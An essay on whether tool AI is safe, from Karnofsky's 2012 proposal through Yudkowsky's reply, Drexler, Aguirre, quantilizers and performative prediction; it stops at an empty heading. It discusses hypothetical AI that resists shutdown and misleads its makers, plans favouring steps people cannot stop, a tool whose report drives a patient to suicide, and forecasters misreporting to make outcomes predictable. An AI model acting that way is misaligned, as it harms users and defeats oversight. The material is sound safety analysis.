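# Tool AI: Are Narrow and Bounded AI Systems Safe by Default?

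## What a tool AI is and why it was expected to be safe

A tool AI is an AI system that computes and reports, while people decide whether to act on what it reports. Route planners, search engines and chess-analysis programs all work this way. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, as does a program that trades shares without asking anyone. Many of the most serious worries about advanced AI concern agents. A very capable agent with a badly chosen goal might gather resources, resist shutdown or mislead its makers, because each would help it achieve the goal. An equally capable system that only answered questions would seem to avoid these dangers, but people who study AI risk have debated since 2012 whether it would.

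The idea entered that debate through Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software at least as able as people at every kind of intellectual work. It hoped for a "Friendly" AGI, an agent whose utility function (the formula by which it scores possible futures) would make it safe to release. Karnofsky thought this plan was itself dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that the machine would be friendly. He argued that complex plans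 usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that this one depended on a single untested launch. He proposed that people instead build something they could question and correct.

### Two instruction sets

Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two short programs that both begin by calculating, from a data set D, which action would maximise some parameter P. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, giving the best action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that score well.

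A little notation shows how much the two have in common. Write *f*(*a*, D) for the outcome that the program predicts if someone takes action *a*, and P(·) for the score of an outcome. Both programs compute

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of P( *f*(*a*, D) ),

which means the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. The tool displays *a*\* and the reasoning behind it; the agent does *a*\*. The whole difference lies in the last line of the program.

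Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Karnofsky granted that one can fit a utility function to any program's behaviour, but he argued that no single quantity drives the operation of Google Maps, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He thought the same of every other application he knew, including Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could run as an agent or as a tool. On television it spoke its answers, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

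Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and a long email exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). There he sketched the code of a "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a scoring formula. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed data set, scores the outcome and keeps the best action found so far. It then reports that action through an interface that breaks it into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Only the prediction function would have to do more than people and computers could in 2011, and Karnofsky pictured it as predicting the way humans do, but on better hardware. No line of the program could acquire computers or rewrite the program itself. The program might suggest such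 steps, but someone else would have to take them.

Karnofsky supposed that the tool could design superweapons and cure every disease. Tallinn was concerned about its prediction function, on which the rest of the sketch depended.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case of 2012 runs as follows.

1. Calculating the best action is a separate step from carrying it out, so programmers can write the calculation and leave out the execution.
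2. A program that only calculates and reports wants nothing. None of its instructions amounts to "make P as large as possible in the world".
3. A program that wants nothing has no reason to deceive. It may misread a question and put the wrong option at the top of its list, but it will not do so as a trick.
4. A person reads the report and decides what to do, and is free to adjust the question, ask again or drop the matter.

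Karnofsky concluded that an AGI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and "far more safe" than the same AGI in agent mode. It might also help its users work out how to build a safe agent, if they still wanted one.

His premises depend on one another, and he supported some better than others. He had good evidence that the software of his day separated calculating from acting. For AGI, he relied on an intuition that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any, and he added that he was not highly confident of it. Even if calculating is separate from acting, the program lacks wants only if its calculation contains no goal beyond answering the question. Its honesty depends in turn on its lack of wants. A human decision protects people only when the program's report is accurate and the reader can understand it, since someone who approves a plan based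 on a false summary has not checked the plan.

Karnofsky made the definition more exact by answering objections he had heard in conversation. His answers appear in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a part of his critique that a member of the discussion site LessWrong reposted. Some people had told him that AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would end up as an agent. He answered that people could put a tool inside an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of ability, and produces another tool. Others feared that a system would act dangerously just to gather the data it needed. He replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed, apart perhaps from a few simple and safe ways of looking things up, and that it reports when more data would help and proposes how to get it.

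He did allow that once people had seen a certain kind of data collection work as intended, they might let the system do it without human review, one domain at a time. In his account, the line between tool and agent could therefore shift with experience.

The remaining objection was that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky did not deny this, but he thought that people so reckless would also ignore any theory of friendliness, and that the remedy was security against them.

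Karnofsky also distinguished a tool from an oracle. In the simplest sense, an oracle is an AI system limited to answering questions, and in the 2011 emails he called his Google Maps AGI a form of oracle. By 2012 he had noticed that the institute's writers usually meant something else: an agent with its own goals, confined to a box, whose keepers hoped to force answers out of it. Another version had a carefully designed utility function that made it "wish" to be helpful. Karnofsky's tool differed from both because it had no goals to restrain or design.

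### Passive, narrow and bounded

Google Maps is a persuasive example partly because it is harmless in more than one way. It takes no action beyond giving answers, and it covers little besides travel. The example alone doesn't show which of these limits makes it safe. Writers on tool AI have relied on three properties that are easy to confuse.

A *passive* system is allowed to give answers but takes no other action. In TWiT's interview summary *Beyond Tool AI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes such tools as systems that "sit there until you ask them to do something". A *narrow* system is competent in only one domain or a few. A *bounded* system has effects that stay within a chosen domain and within limits there, whether or not it acts on its own.

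A system can be passive, narrow or bounded without having the other two properties. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject and has no connection to other software is passive but not narrow. It is not bounded either, since people may act on its advice in medicine, finance or war. A bot that bids in online auctions with no spending limit is narrow, but it acts without approval and its owner's losses have no limit. A general-purpose agent on a sealed test computer that its operators wipe after each session is neither passive nor narrow, but it is bounded because its effects stay inside the machine as long as the seal holds. The Bounded AI proposal relies on boundedness, so it allows some agents.

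Karnofsky's argument is only about passivity. The system he had in mind was fully general, so it lacks the narrowness that reassures people about a route planner.

### Drexler's services and Aguirre's circles

Two later writers defined the safer kind of AI differently. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, based his account on services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defines services as tasks performed to serve a client, and says they typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts this with an agentic AGI, which pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

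Drexler's leading example is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology might help it translate better, but good engineering would direct all of that knowledge and computing time to the text it was given, and the task would not reward long-term planning. Drexler therefore argued that even great knowledge and ability do not by themselves produce an agent with far-reaching aims. He held that many such services together, including services that develop new services, could supply everything people want from AGI without a general agent. Developers would keep the development process separate from the systems they release, so that each released version would be a fixed product they could test.

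Drexler's services need not be tools in Karnofsky's sense. A self-driving car takes actions, and Drexler counts the planning, perception and guidance inside it as services. He treats agents as one class of product that services can supply. His limits apply to a service's task, resources and time, but not to the later effects of its work. For example, a translation service could stay within its limits and still produce a pamphlet that starts a riot. One chapter of Drexler's report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and its headings include help for bad actors, addictive applications and the easier development of dangerous agents.

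*Engineering the future* (2025), a chapter on alternatives to AGI in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, uses "Tool AI" to mean systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to pursue goals independently, generality is the ability to work across many domains, and intelligence is the ability to match or exceed human performance. The essay's interactive edition shows these as three overlapping circles, with AGI where all three overlap. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology, wants nobody to build AGI for now.

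Under this scheme, the least troublesome systems have one property and little of the others. Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program (highly capable, but narrow and easy to control). Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. The meaning of "tool" had changed considerably since 2012. The bidding bot acts on its own, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it is a tool by Aguirre's. Evidence about the safety of "tool AI" in one sense may therefore not apply to the other.

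Aguirre writes that being more of a tool means only that a system is not inherently unsafe, not that it is inherently safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw injures people who use it badly or have bad luck, while a tiger has its own purposes, which the owner's skill cannot remove.

### Three claims under one name

The chainsaw is a useful test for what people mean when they call tool AI safe, because they may mean any of three things.

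**Tools are safe by default.** On this view, a system that only reports needs no special safety work. Karnofsky came closest to this view in 2011, when he told Tallinn that the Google Maps AGI would be safe if its user had good intentions and let other people put checks on him. But he had already called a predictor of that power "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever he wanted. Tallinn took this as agreement that the system was not safe, given the risk of misuse through a bug or malice.

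Karnofsky (2016) recalls in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that for some time he thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for explaining why so few AI experts worried. He changed his mind as he came to know the field better. People still often say that AI is only a tool, though this need not imply that it is safe. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, maintains that present machines lack the forethought and intention that agency requires and should stay firmly under human control. She also warns against growing too dependent on them. Neither she nor Karnofsky held that tools are safe however people use them.

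Karnofsky concluded in 2012 that **tools are safer than agents**, even agents built with the best theory of friendliness that anyone could reasonably hope for. Critics could accept a weak form of this claim. Stuart Armstrong, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, examined the two instruction sets in *Tools versus agents* (2012) and judged a superintelligent tool "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much". Aguirre's comparison of a chainsaw with a tiger implies a larger difference in safety.

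**Tools can be made safe with work.** Aguirre agrees, with reservations. He thinks tools about as powerful as the leading systems of 2025 are probably manageable, given will and coordination. For systems that act on their own, he wants a guarantee in the form of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Drexler also takes this position, since he presents the services model partly as a prescription for responsible developers. Even Tallinn, who doubted that the Google Maps AGI was safe, thought mechanisms that limit an oracle's use of resources were a promising subject for research.

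Each claim needs different evidence. One passive system that does serious harm in ordinary use is enough to refute the claim that tools are safe by default. It doesn't show that tools are no safer than agents, because an equally capable agent might have done worse. Comparing them would require giving both the same work. Whether people can make a tool safe depends on the particular system, its users, and the safeguards and their drawbacks. A tool may be safer than an agent and still need safeguards and trained users.

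### From question to effect

The operator, the person who uses a tool AI, asks it a question. The system computes an answer, and the operator decides whether to act on it. That decision has effects, some of them on people who never saw the question.

Karnofsky's premises apply at different points on this path. The premise that the program wants nothing is about the computation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, directed his 2012 reply at it. The premise that the program has no reason to deceive is about the answer. An answer may also change the events it predicts once people hear it. The decision is only as good as the operator's understanding and intentions. The size of the effect also depends on the field, since a wrong turn delays a driver by ten minutes, while a recipe for a poison can kill people. If a tool's owner connects it to software that carries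 out whatever it recommends, no human makes the decision, and the writer Gwern Branwen has argued that owners will have strong reasons to do this.

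## How a search for the best answer can return a dangerous one

Before a tool can report its best answer, it has to find one. Karnofsky's argument treats this search as harmless because it changes nothing outside the computer. In the notation used earlier, the code for the Google Maps AGI in the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn comes to five lines:

1. Turn the user's request into a score P.
2. Go through the list of possible actions, taking each action *a* in turn.
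3. Predict the outcome *f*(*a*, D).
4. If P gives this outcome the highest score so far, keep *a* as the best action, *a*\*.
5. Report *a*\*.

Line 4 only compares two numbers. The other lines each name a task but leave out how a computer would do it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) counted four unexplained components: one to work out the user's goal, one to model the world, one to plan, and one to give the user an explanation. He called them "magical", a technical term for components whose workings nobody has yet described.

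### Four missing components

Karnofsky expected the function in line 1 to understand a request about as well as a person would. People leave many wishes unstated. Someone who asks for the cheapest way across town does not add that it should be legal, so if P measures only cost, the top answer may be to dodge the fare. This function looks less mysterious than it did in 2012, since today's language models usually infer the unstated part of an everyday request. But a plan that affects millions of people involves many more wishes, some of which the person asking may never have thought about.

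Line 2 can't run as written. A plan with 20 steps and 100 choices at each step has 10⁴⁰ possible versions, far too many to check. Google Maps does not check every route either. Yudkowsky said he would begin such a program with A\* search (pronounced "A star"), a standard textbook method. A\* builds routes outward from the starting point. For each partial route, it adds the travel time so far to an estimate of the time remaining, such as the time a straight-line drive to the destination would take. It then extends the partial route with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining time, A\* finds the fastest route. A variant called weighted A\* multiplies the estimate by a number *w* greater than 1. It usually runs faster because it examines fewer routes, but it guarantees only that its route takes at most *w* times as long as the fastest one. If *w* is 1.5 and the fastest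 route takes 60 minutes, the driver could get one that takes 90.

Which acceptable route the program returns depends on the details of its algorithm, even when it computes the exact score of every route it examines. Yudkowsky expected the same of general planning. The answer would depend on both the score and the kinds of plan the algorithm generates easily, so an inspector who had read and approved P still could not tell what the tool would recommend.

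Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much harder it can be to find an answer than to score one. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to a cube, so line 3 is easy. But there is no perfect way to measure how many turns separate two positions. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this using original mathematics and a cluster of computers.

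This counts against Karnofsky's picture of line 3, in which the tool predicts the way humans do but on better hardware. Running human intuition faster doesn't produce a 20-move solution. A planner that beats human experts at such problems has to do research and write its own programs. One reader of the reply added that such a system seems both more effective and riskier than a chess program with a fixed search. This doesn't make the planner dangerous, but it weakens Karnofsky's assurance that no line of the code could do anything except predict, compare and report, because a program able to do what he hoped for would contain much more than those lines.

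### A cure that costs nothing

Line 5 leaves as much work unstated as the search does. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but a plan to reorganise a country's economy cannot be tested that way.

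Designers might respond by making P reward accurate reports and plans that the user can understand. Yudkowsky answered with an example from Viliam Bur, a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction of an early death has come true. If P instead rewards only a good outcome, the tool may tell the user something false that leads to that outcome. If P rewards happiness, reports that persuade people to take drugs score highly.

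The fatal answer in Bur's example appears only if the program's search also covers what to tell the user. Karnofsky's program scores the outcomes of actions and then reports the winner by a fixed procedure. It never scores the outcome of the report, so it has no way to pick a report for its effect on the patient. Commenters on *Tools versus agents* discussed the same difference, between a program that produces whatever list of plans would do most for P once people had read it and one that correctly lists the plans that would score well if someone carried them out. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could explain a superhuman plan in the second way without reasoning about how its listener would take each statement.

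He and Karnofsky debated this in the comments, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures that do not maximise anything. People would inspect the policy, adjust the score until the result looked safe, and carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the work only after repeated success.

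Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining a vast range of programs that might generate them. Nobody can say which part of it, if any, represents a patient or a city. It could print only raw output signals, and P can score only the inputs. Even a more readable program would have to choose which effects to mention, because a full list would be too long to read. If its plan frees computer storage by erasing everyone's music, it may not mention the music unless it treats music as something people value.

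Karnofsky answered that ordinary software overcomes such difficulties all the time. He could not follow a raw record of Google Maps's calculations, but its map shows him what a route involves, and developers improve such programs by trial and error. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why. Trial and error works best where mistakes show early and do little damage, and Karnofsky's scheme also needs people to recognise a bad policy before they carry it out.

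### Selecting the top score also selects errors

Suppose all four components work fairly well and the score is only somewhat inaccurate. Choosing the plan with the highest score makes the inaccuracy matter more, because a plan can reach the top of the list either by being good or by being overrated.

A tool might score 1,000 candidate plans and return the one with the highest score. Suppose the true value V of each plan comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tool can't observe V, only a score S = V + *e*, where the error *e* is also standard normal and is independent of V. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since value and error contribute equally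 to the spread, the average value of a plan with score S is S/2. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, half its score. The best plan on the list is worth about 3.2, but the tool usually doesn't pick it.

Nothing here is alarming yet, because a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average and the tool has found a much better one. A longer search helps more, and among a million candidates the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The user would go wrong only by taking the score as the plan's actual worth.

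The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has tails that thin out very slowly, the winner among 1,000 plans scores above 460 about half the time. No plan's true value is close to that, so almost the whole score is error, and the winner is worth on average about as much as a plan picked at random. Searching longer increases the winner's error without finding a better plan. If the most overrated plans also tend to be harmful, the search does worse than picking a plan at random.

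Errors in a real system's score often lean one way, because the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want. *Thinking of tool AIs*, a LessWrong post, gives YouTube's recommendation algorithm as an example. Expected watch time heavily influences how the algorithm ranks a video, though few people want to spend most of their day watching videos. On faster hardware, the algorithm would use the same proxy to find videos that hold viewers even longer. The post describes a scenario in which people watch almost all day, while the algorithm remains quite tool-like and doesn't resist being switched off. A commenter objected that YouTube would become illegal before that happened.

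Chemists have measured how a search exploits errors in a narrower tool. In computer-aided drug design, a generator proposes molecules, and a model trained on laboratory results predicts how likely each is to act on a chosen protein. Philipp Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, split the laboratory data into two halves and had generators search for molecules that scored well with a model trained on the first half. They then scored the same molecules with two control models, one trained on the same half from a different random start and one trained on the other half. The generators raised the first model's score more than the control scores. A real gain in activity should have raised all three, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks of the first model.

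Later work by Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, traced the fault to the scoring models, which already disagreed about molecules in the original data before any generator had searched. With more suitable models, the generated molecules scored well on the control models too. This fits, because a search can exploit only the errors in its score. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes about molecules unlike any in that data.

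### Dangerous steps in effective plans

A tool that scores plans exactly against the stated goal could still rank a harmful one first. Suppose a health ministry asks for the plan most likely to end malaria worldwide within a year. Any such plan needs money, factories and the cooperation of dozens of governments, and the one most likely to succeed may include ways to coerce a government that refuses. If the ministry follows that plan, its own staff will do the coercing, without the tool having taken any action or made an error about malaria.

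In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that some narrow tools already outperform people. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists calculators as his example of a narrow superintelligent oracle. For harder problems, Bostrom expected programmers to specify what counts as a solution and use a powerful search to find one. The search might return a solution that meets the specification in a way nobody intended. It might also become sophisticated enough to plan its own work, and its plan for answering a hard question could include taking over more computers.

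Bostrom illustrated the first danger with an experiment that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search instead produced a radio receiver, which used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The experimenters wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, but they rewarded any circuit that output one.

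A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's session on tools, took Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. Others disagreed. One observed that he could pause a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and predict its next steps exactly even when he could hardly predict its result. Another argued that tools are safer because they do nothing until someone asks. For transparent programs, at least, these are good replies to the fear that a search will seize computers while it runs, but they don't rule out a dangerous step in the plan the program prints.

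In a series of online conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether an AI could devise powerful plans without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky argued that a plan able to bring about a very difficult result is dangerous whoever devised it, because a search for steps that reliably lead to that result favours steps that overcome obstacles, including people. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction, and that such abstractions become messier when they are applied to the real world.

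*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a fictional language model that has no goals, keeps no memory between calls and does the equivalent of about ten seconds of thinking at a time. Its operator asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the operator asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

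The operator reads the script and declines to run it. If he had run it, Veedrac writes, it might have crashed or placed a pile of unwanted orders. In the worst case, some of the programs it launches would improve how the others work together until the whole became a self-improving agent. The model proposed the script only because it was a good answer and the necessary tool was available. Forbidding this answer doesn't help much. When the operator bars the model from calling itself, it suggests calling another model. When he asks only for advice on running a factory, he ends up with self-replicating machines that a single wrong message could turn against everyone. Veedrac concludes that great skill at general tasks puts dangerous things within people's reach, and that agents are the most effective of those things.

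*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* concedes that without an agent it is easier to refrain from acting on a dangerous answer. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version called the claim that agency is independent of optimising power clearly false on any reasonable definition, and complained that the post presented an intuition as an argument. The complaint is partly fair, since the post's story is fiction and its worst ending needs a long series of lucky steps. The first step needs much less luck, because a script that calls a model repeatedly is easy to write.

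*Tools versus agents* adds a reason why the dangerous steps might be hard to see. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the second murder, so the plan would never reach its goal, and a tool that predicts this will give it a low score. The plans that score well are ones people can't stop once started, or don't want to stop until it is too late. The tool will favor these plans without any wish to deceive, provided that the prediction in line 3 covers how people will behave as they carry out the plan.

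These arguments apply to some goals more than others. The best translation of a letter is a page of text, and the most precise measurement of a crystal is a number, so neither goal leaves much room for a ruthless step. Goals that have tight deadlines or require changing many people's behaviour leave a great deal of room. A score that counted harm to bystanders would rank coercive plans lower, but someone would have to write that score, so the problem in line 1 remains.

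### Showing the alternatives

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* already answered part of this problem, because the tool it describes reports more than its top-ranked action. If the first plan for ending malaria involves coercion, the ministry can consider the second.

In the worked example, if the tool with normal errors displays its ten highest-scoring plans instead of one, their average value is about 1.9. An operator who can judge true value perfectly would pick a plan worth about 3.0, close to the 3.2 of the best plan among all 1,000. This removes most of the loss from scoring errors, because the operator's judgement does not share the tool's errors. But an operator who relies on the same flawed measure as the tool would do no better with ten plans than with one. Renz and colleagues' control models were useful for the same reason, as a second check whose errors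 were partly different.

Armstrong doubted that operators would get such a clear view. Asked to prevent human suffering, a tool might list dozens of ways to kill everyone, followed by dozens of ways to lobotomise everyone, and the humane plans might not appear at all. He thought even this list would be useful, since the designers could correct the scoring and try again. He worried more about plans whose outcome isn't clear from their steps. An efficient plan would probably be to run one algorithm, fund one laboratory and send one email to a politician, so the reader would depend on the tool's summary to learn what those steps would lead to.

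Designers can't train the summaries by asking people which summary is better, since people don't know what the real plan would do. They can train on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considered better than nothing but weak security. An operator's failure to check a plan is a separate problem.

### Limiting the search

Another approach is to search less. A few days before he sent the five-line program, Karnofsky had emailed Tallinn a two-line one. The user names a hypothetical action, and the program prints a prediction of what would follow. It doesn't compare actions, so it doesn't tend to pick overrated or ruthless ones, but it also can't suggest a plan nobody has thought of. If the user tries 1,000 actions and keeps the one with the best forecast, the choice again favors actions that the program overrates.

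Tallinn thought that any powerful optimiser would be safe only if it stopped at a good enough answer and had limited contact with its environment. He added that a program that maximises is easier to write. Stopping at a good enough answer avoids the top-ranked plans, where the largest errors collect, but it doesn't guarantee a safe plan, since the first acceptable one the search finds may be dangerous.

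Limits can also apply to how people use the result. *Thinking of tool AIs* describes a hypothetical version of YouTube that recommends random videos once a viewer's session passes a set length. This would prevent all-day viewing, but until the limit, the algorithm would still recommend videos like those people had already watched, which could narrow their view of the world.

### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor (2016), then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a mathematical guarantee for limited search. Her method starts from a base distribution γ, a source of plans that people already consider fairly safe, such as the plans that competent human advisers would write. The quantilizer ranks those plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. It imitates the advisers when *q* = 1, and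 as *q* shrinks towards 0 it approaches a program that always picks the plan with the top score.

The guarantee follows from how much the method can raise the probability of any one plan. Drawing only from the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each plan there by at most 1/*q*, and it removes or reduces all the others. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* would do, with *c*(*a*) never negative. Then

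expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under γ.

Suppose that one in a million plans from an adviser would cause a disaster. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/100 picks a disastrous plan with probability at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. A maximiser choosing from the same plans has no such limit, because it will pick a disastrous plan every time if that plan has the highest score.

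The bound holds however wrong the score is, even with heavy-tailed errors, and without anyone knowing which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that, when only a limit on the average harm under γ is known, no other method achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee. The loss in usefulness can be small. In the example with 1,000 plans and normal errors, a random choice among the top ten is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer.

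The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If γ comes from a model that imitates human advisers, its rare outputs may be ones that no adviser would write, and the quantilizer can make them 100 times more likely. Repeated use also raises the total risk. If each question carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent questions is about 63%. The bound also weakens quickly when a tool chooses each step of a plan separately. With *q* = 1/10, six steps can make a harmful sequence up to a million times more likely than under γ.

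Ambitious goals are the hardest case. Suppose that only one in a billion of the adviser's plans would cure a particular disease. Even if the score ranks that plan first, the quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to have a good chance of choosing it. If one in a million plans would be disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

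## Whether a system that only predicts can come to steer events

Karnofsky's two-line program only makes predictions and does not rank plans. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome. When a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the report.

A prediction that changes the chance of the event it predicts is a *performative prediction*. Social scientists have studied such forecasts since the 1940s. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020), a mathematical account of models that alter the data later used to judge them. Any widely read forecast can influence the event it predicts, whatever produced it. It is less clear whether training could produce a predictor that chooses its forecasts because of their effects.

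### Forecasts that make themselves true

Write *p* for the published probability of a bank run and *f*(*p*) for the real chance of one after readers have reacted. A forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so that it is still correct once people have read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which

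*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent here, because if the newspaper publishes any one of them, its readers will behave in a way that makes it correct. Accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish, although the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

A common way to reward forecasters is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. This is a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. Developers train large language models using the same score.

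The expected score of a self-consistent forecast is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is −0.33 at both 10% and 90%, because the formula is symmetric in *p* and 1 − *p*. If depositors were more nervous, so that the upper self-consistent forecast was 98% instead of 90%, its expected score would be −0.10. A forecaster selected for accuracy after publication would then do better by publishing the 98% forecast, since a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one that might or might not happen. The score rewards certainty whether or not the outcome is harmful, so if the lower forecast were 1%, it would score −0.06 and the same selection would favour the forecast that leaves the bank safe.

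Forecasters can score even higher by being slightly wrong. In the original example, a forecast of about 97% has the best expected score, −0.25, which is better than that of any of the three self-consistent forecasts. Publishing it raises the real chance of a run to about 94%. Overstating the danger lowers the score a little, but it also makes the run more certain, which raises the score by more.

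Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is the usual case. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are worlds with exactly one self-consistent forecast where a different forecast scores better. If *f* varies smoothly and at random, under conditions they specify, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is both self-consistent and strictly between 0 and 1. They simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. The forecast had a simple linear influence in these toy worlds, so the figure is weak evidence of how far a real forecaster would stray.

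Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. These rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in his model of yes-or-no questions. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error below a certain size in every case, even when the forecast's influence has a known limit.

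### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and the government imposes distancing only when a forecast puts the chance of an outbreak above 50%. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it, so neither is accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this case to argue for conditional forecasts. The forecaster reports a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both statements remain true whatever the government does, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's decision.

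Forecasting the outcome of each option seems a good format for a tool because it leaves the choice to people, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose an outbreak has a 50% chance under policy A and a 90% chance under policy B, and the government picks whichever policy has the lower forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 90%, the government picks A and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If it instead reports 95% for A and 90% for B, the government picks B and the expected score rises to −0.33. The public then faces a higher risk of an outbreak, and the false forecast for A goes undetected because the government never tries A.

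Boeken and colleagues proved a general version of this failure and offered two remedies. One ties the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out for the person making it. The other scores forecasts with an unbiased estimate of how far they were from the true probabilities. The first remedy gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which a tool was supposed to avoid, and is safe only if the measure of a good outcome is right.

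### Where the incentive comes from

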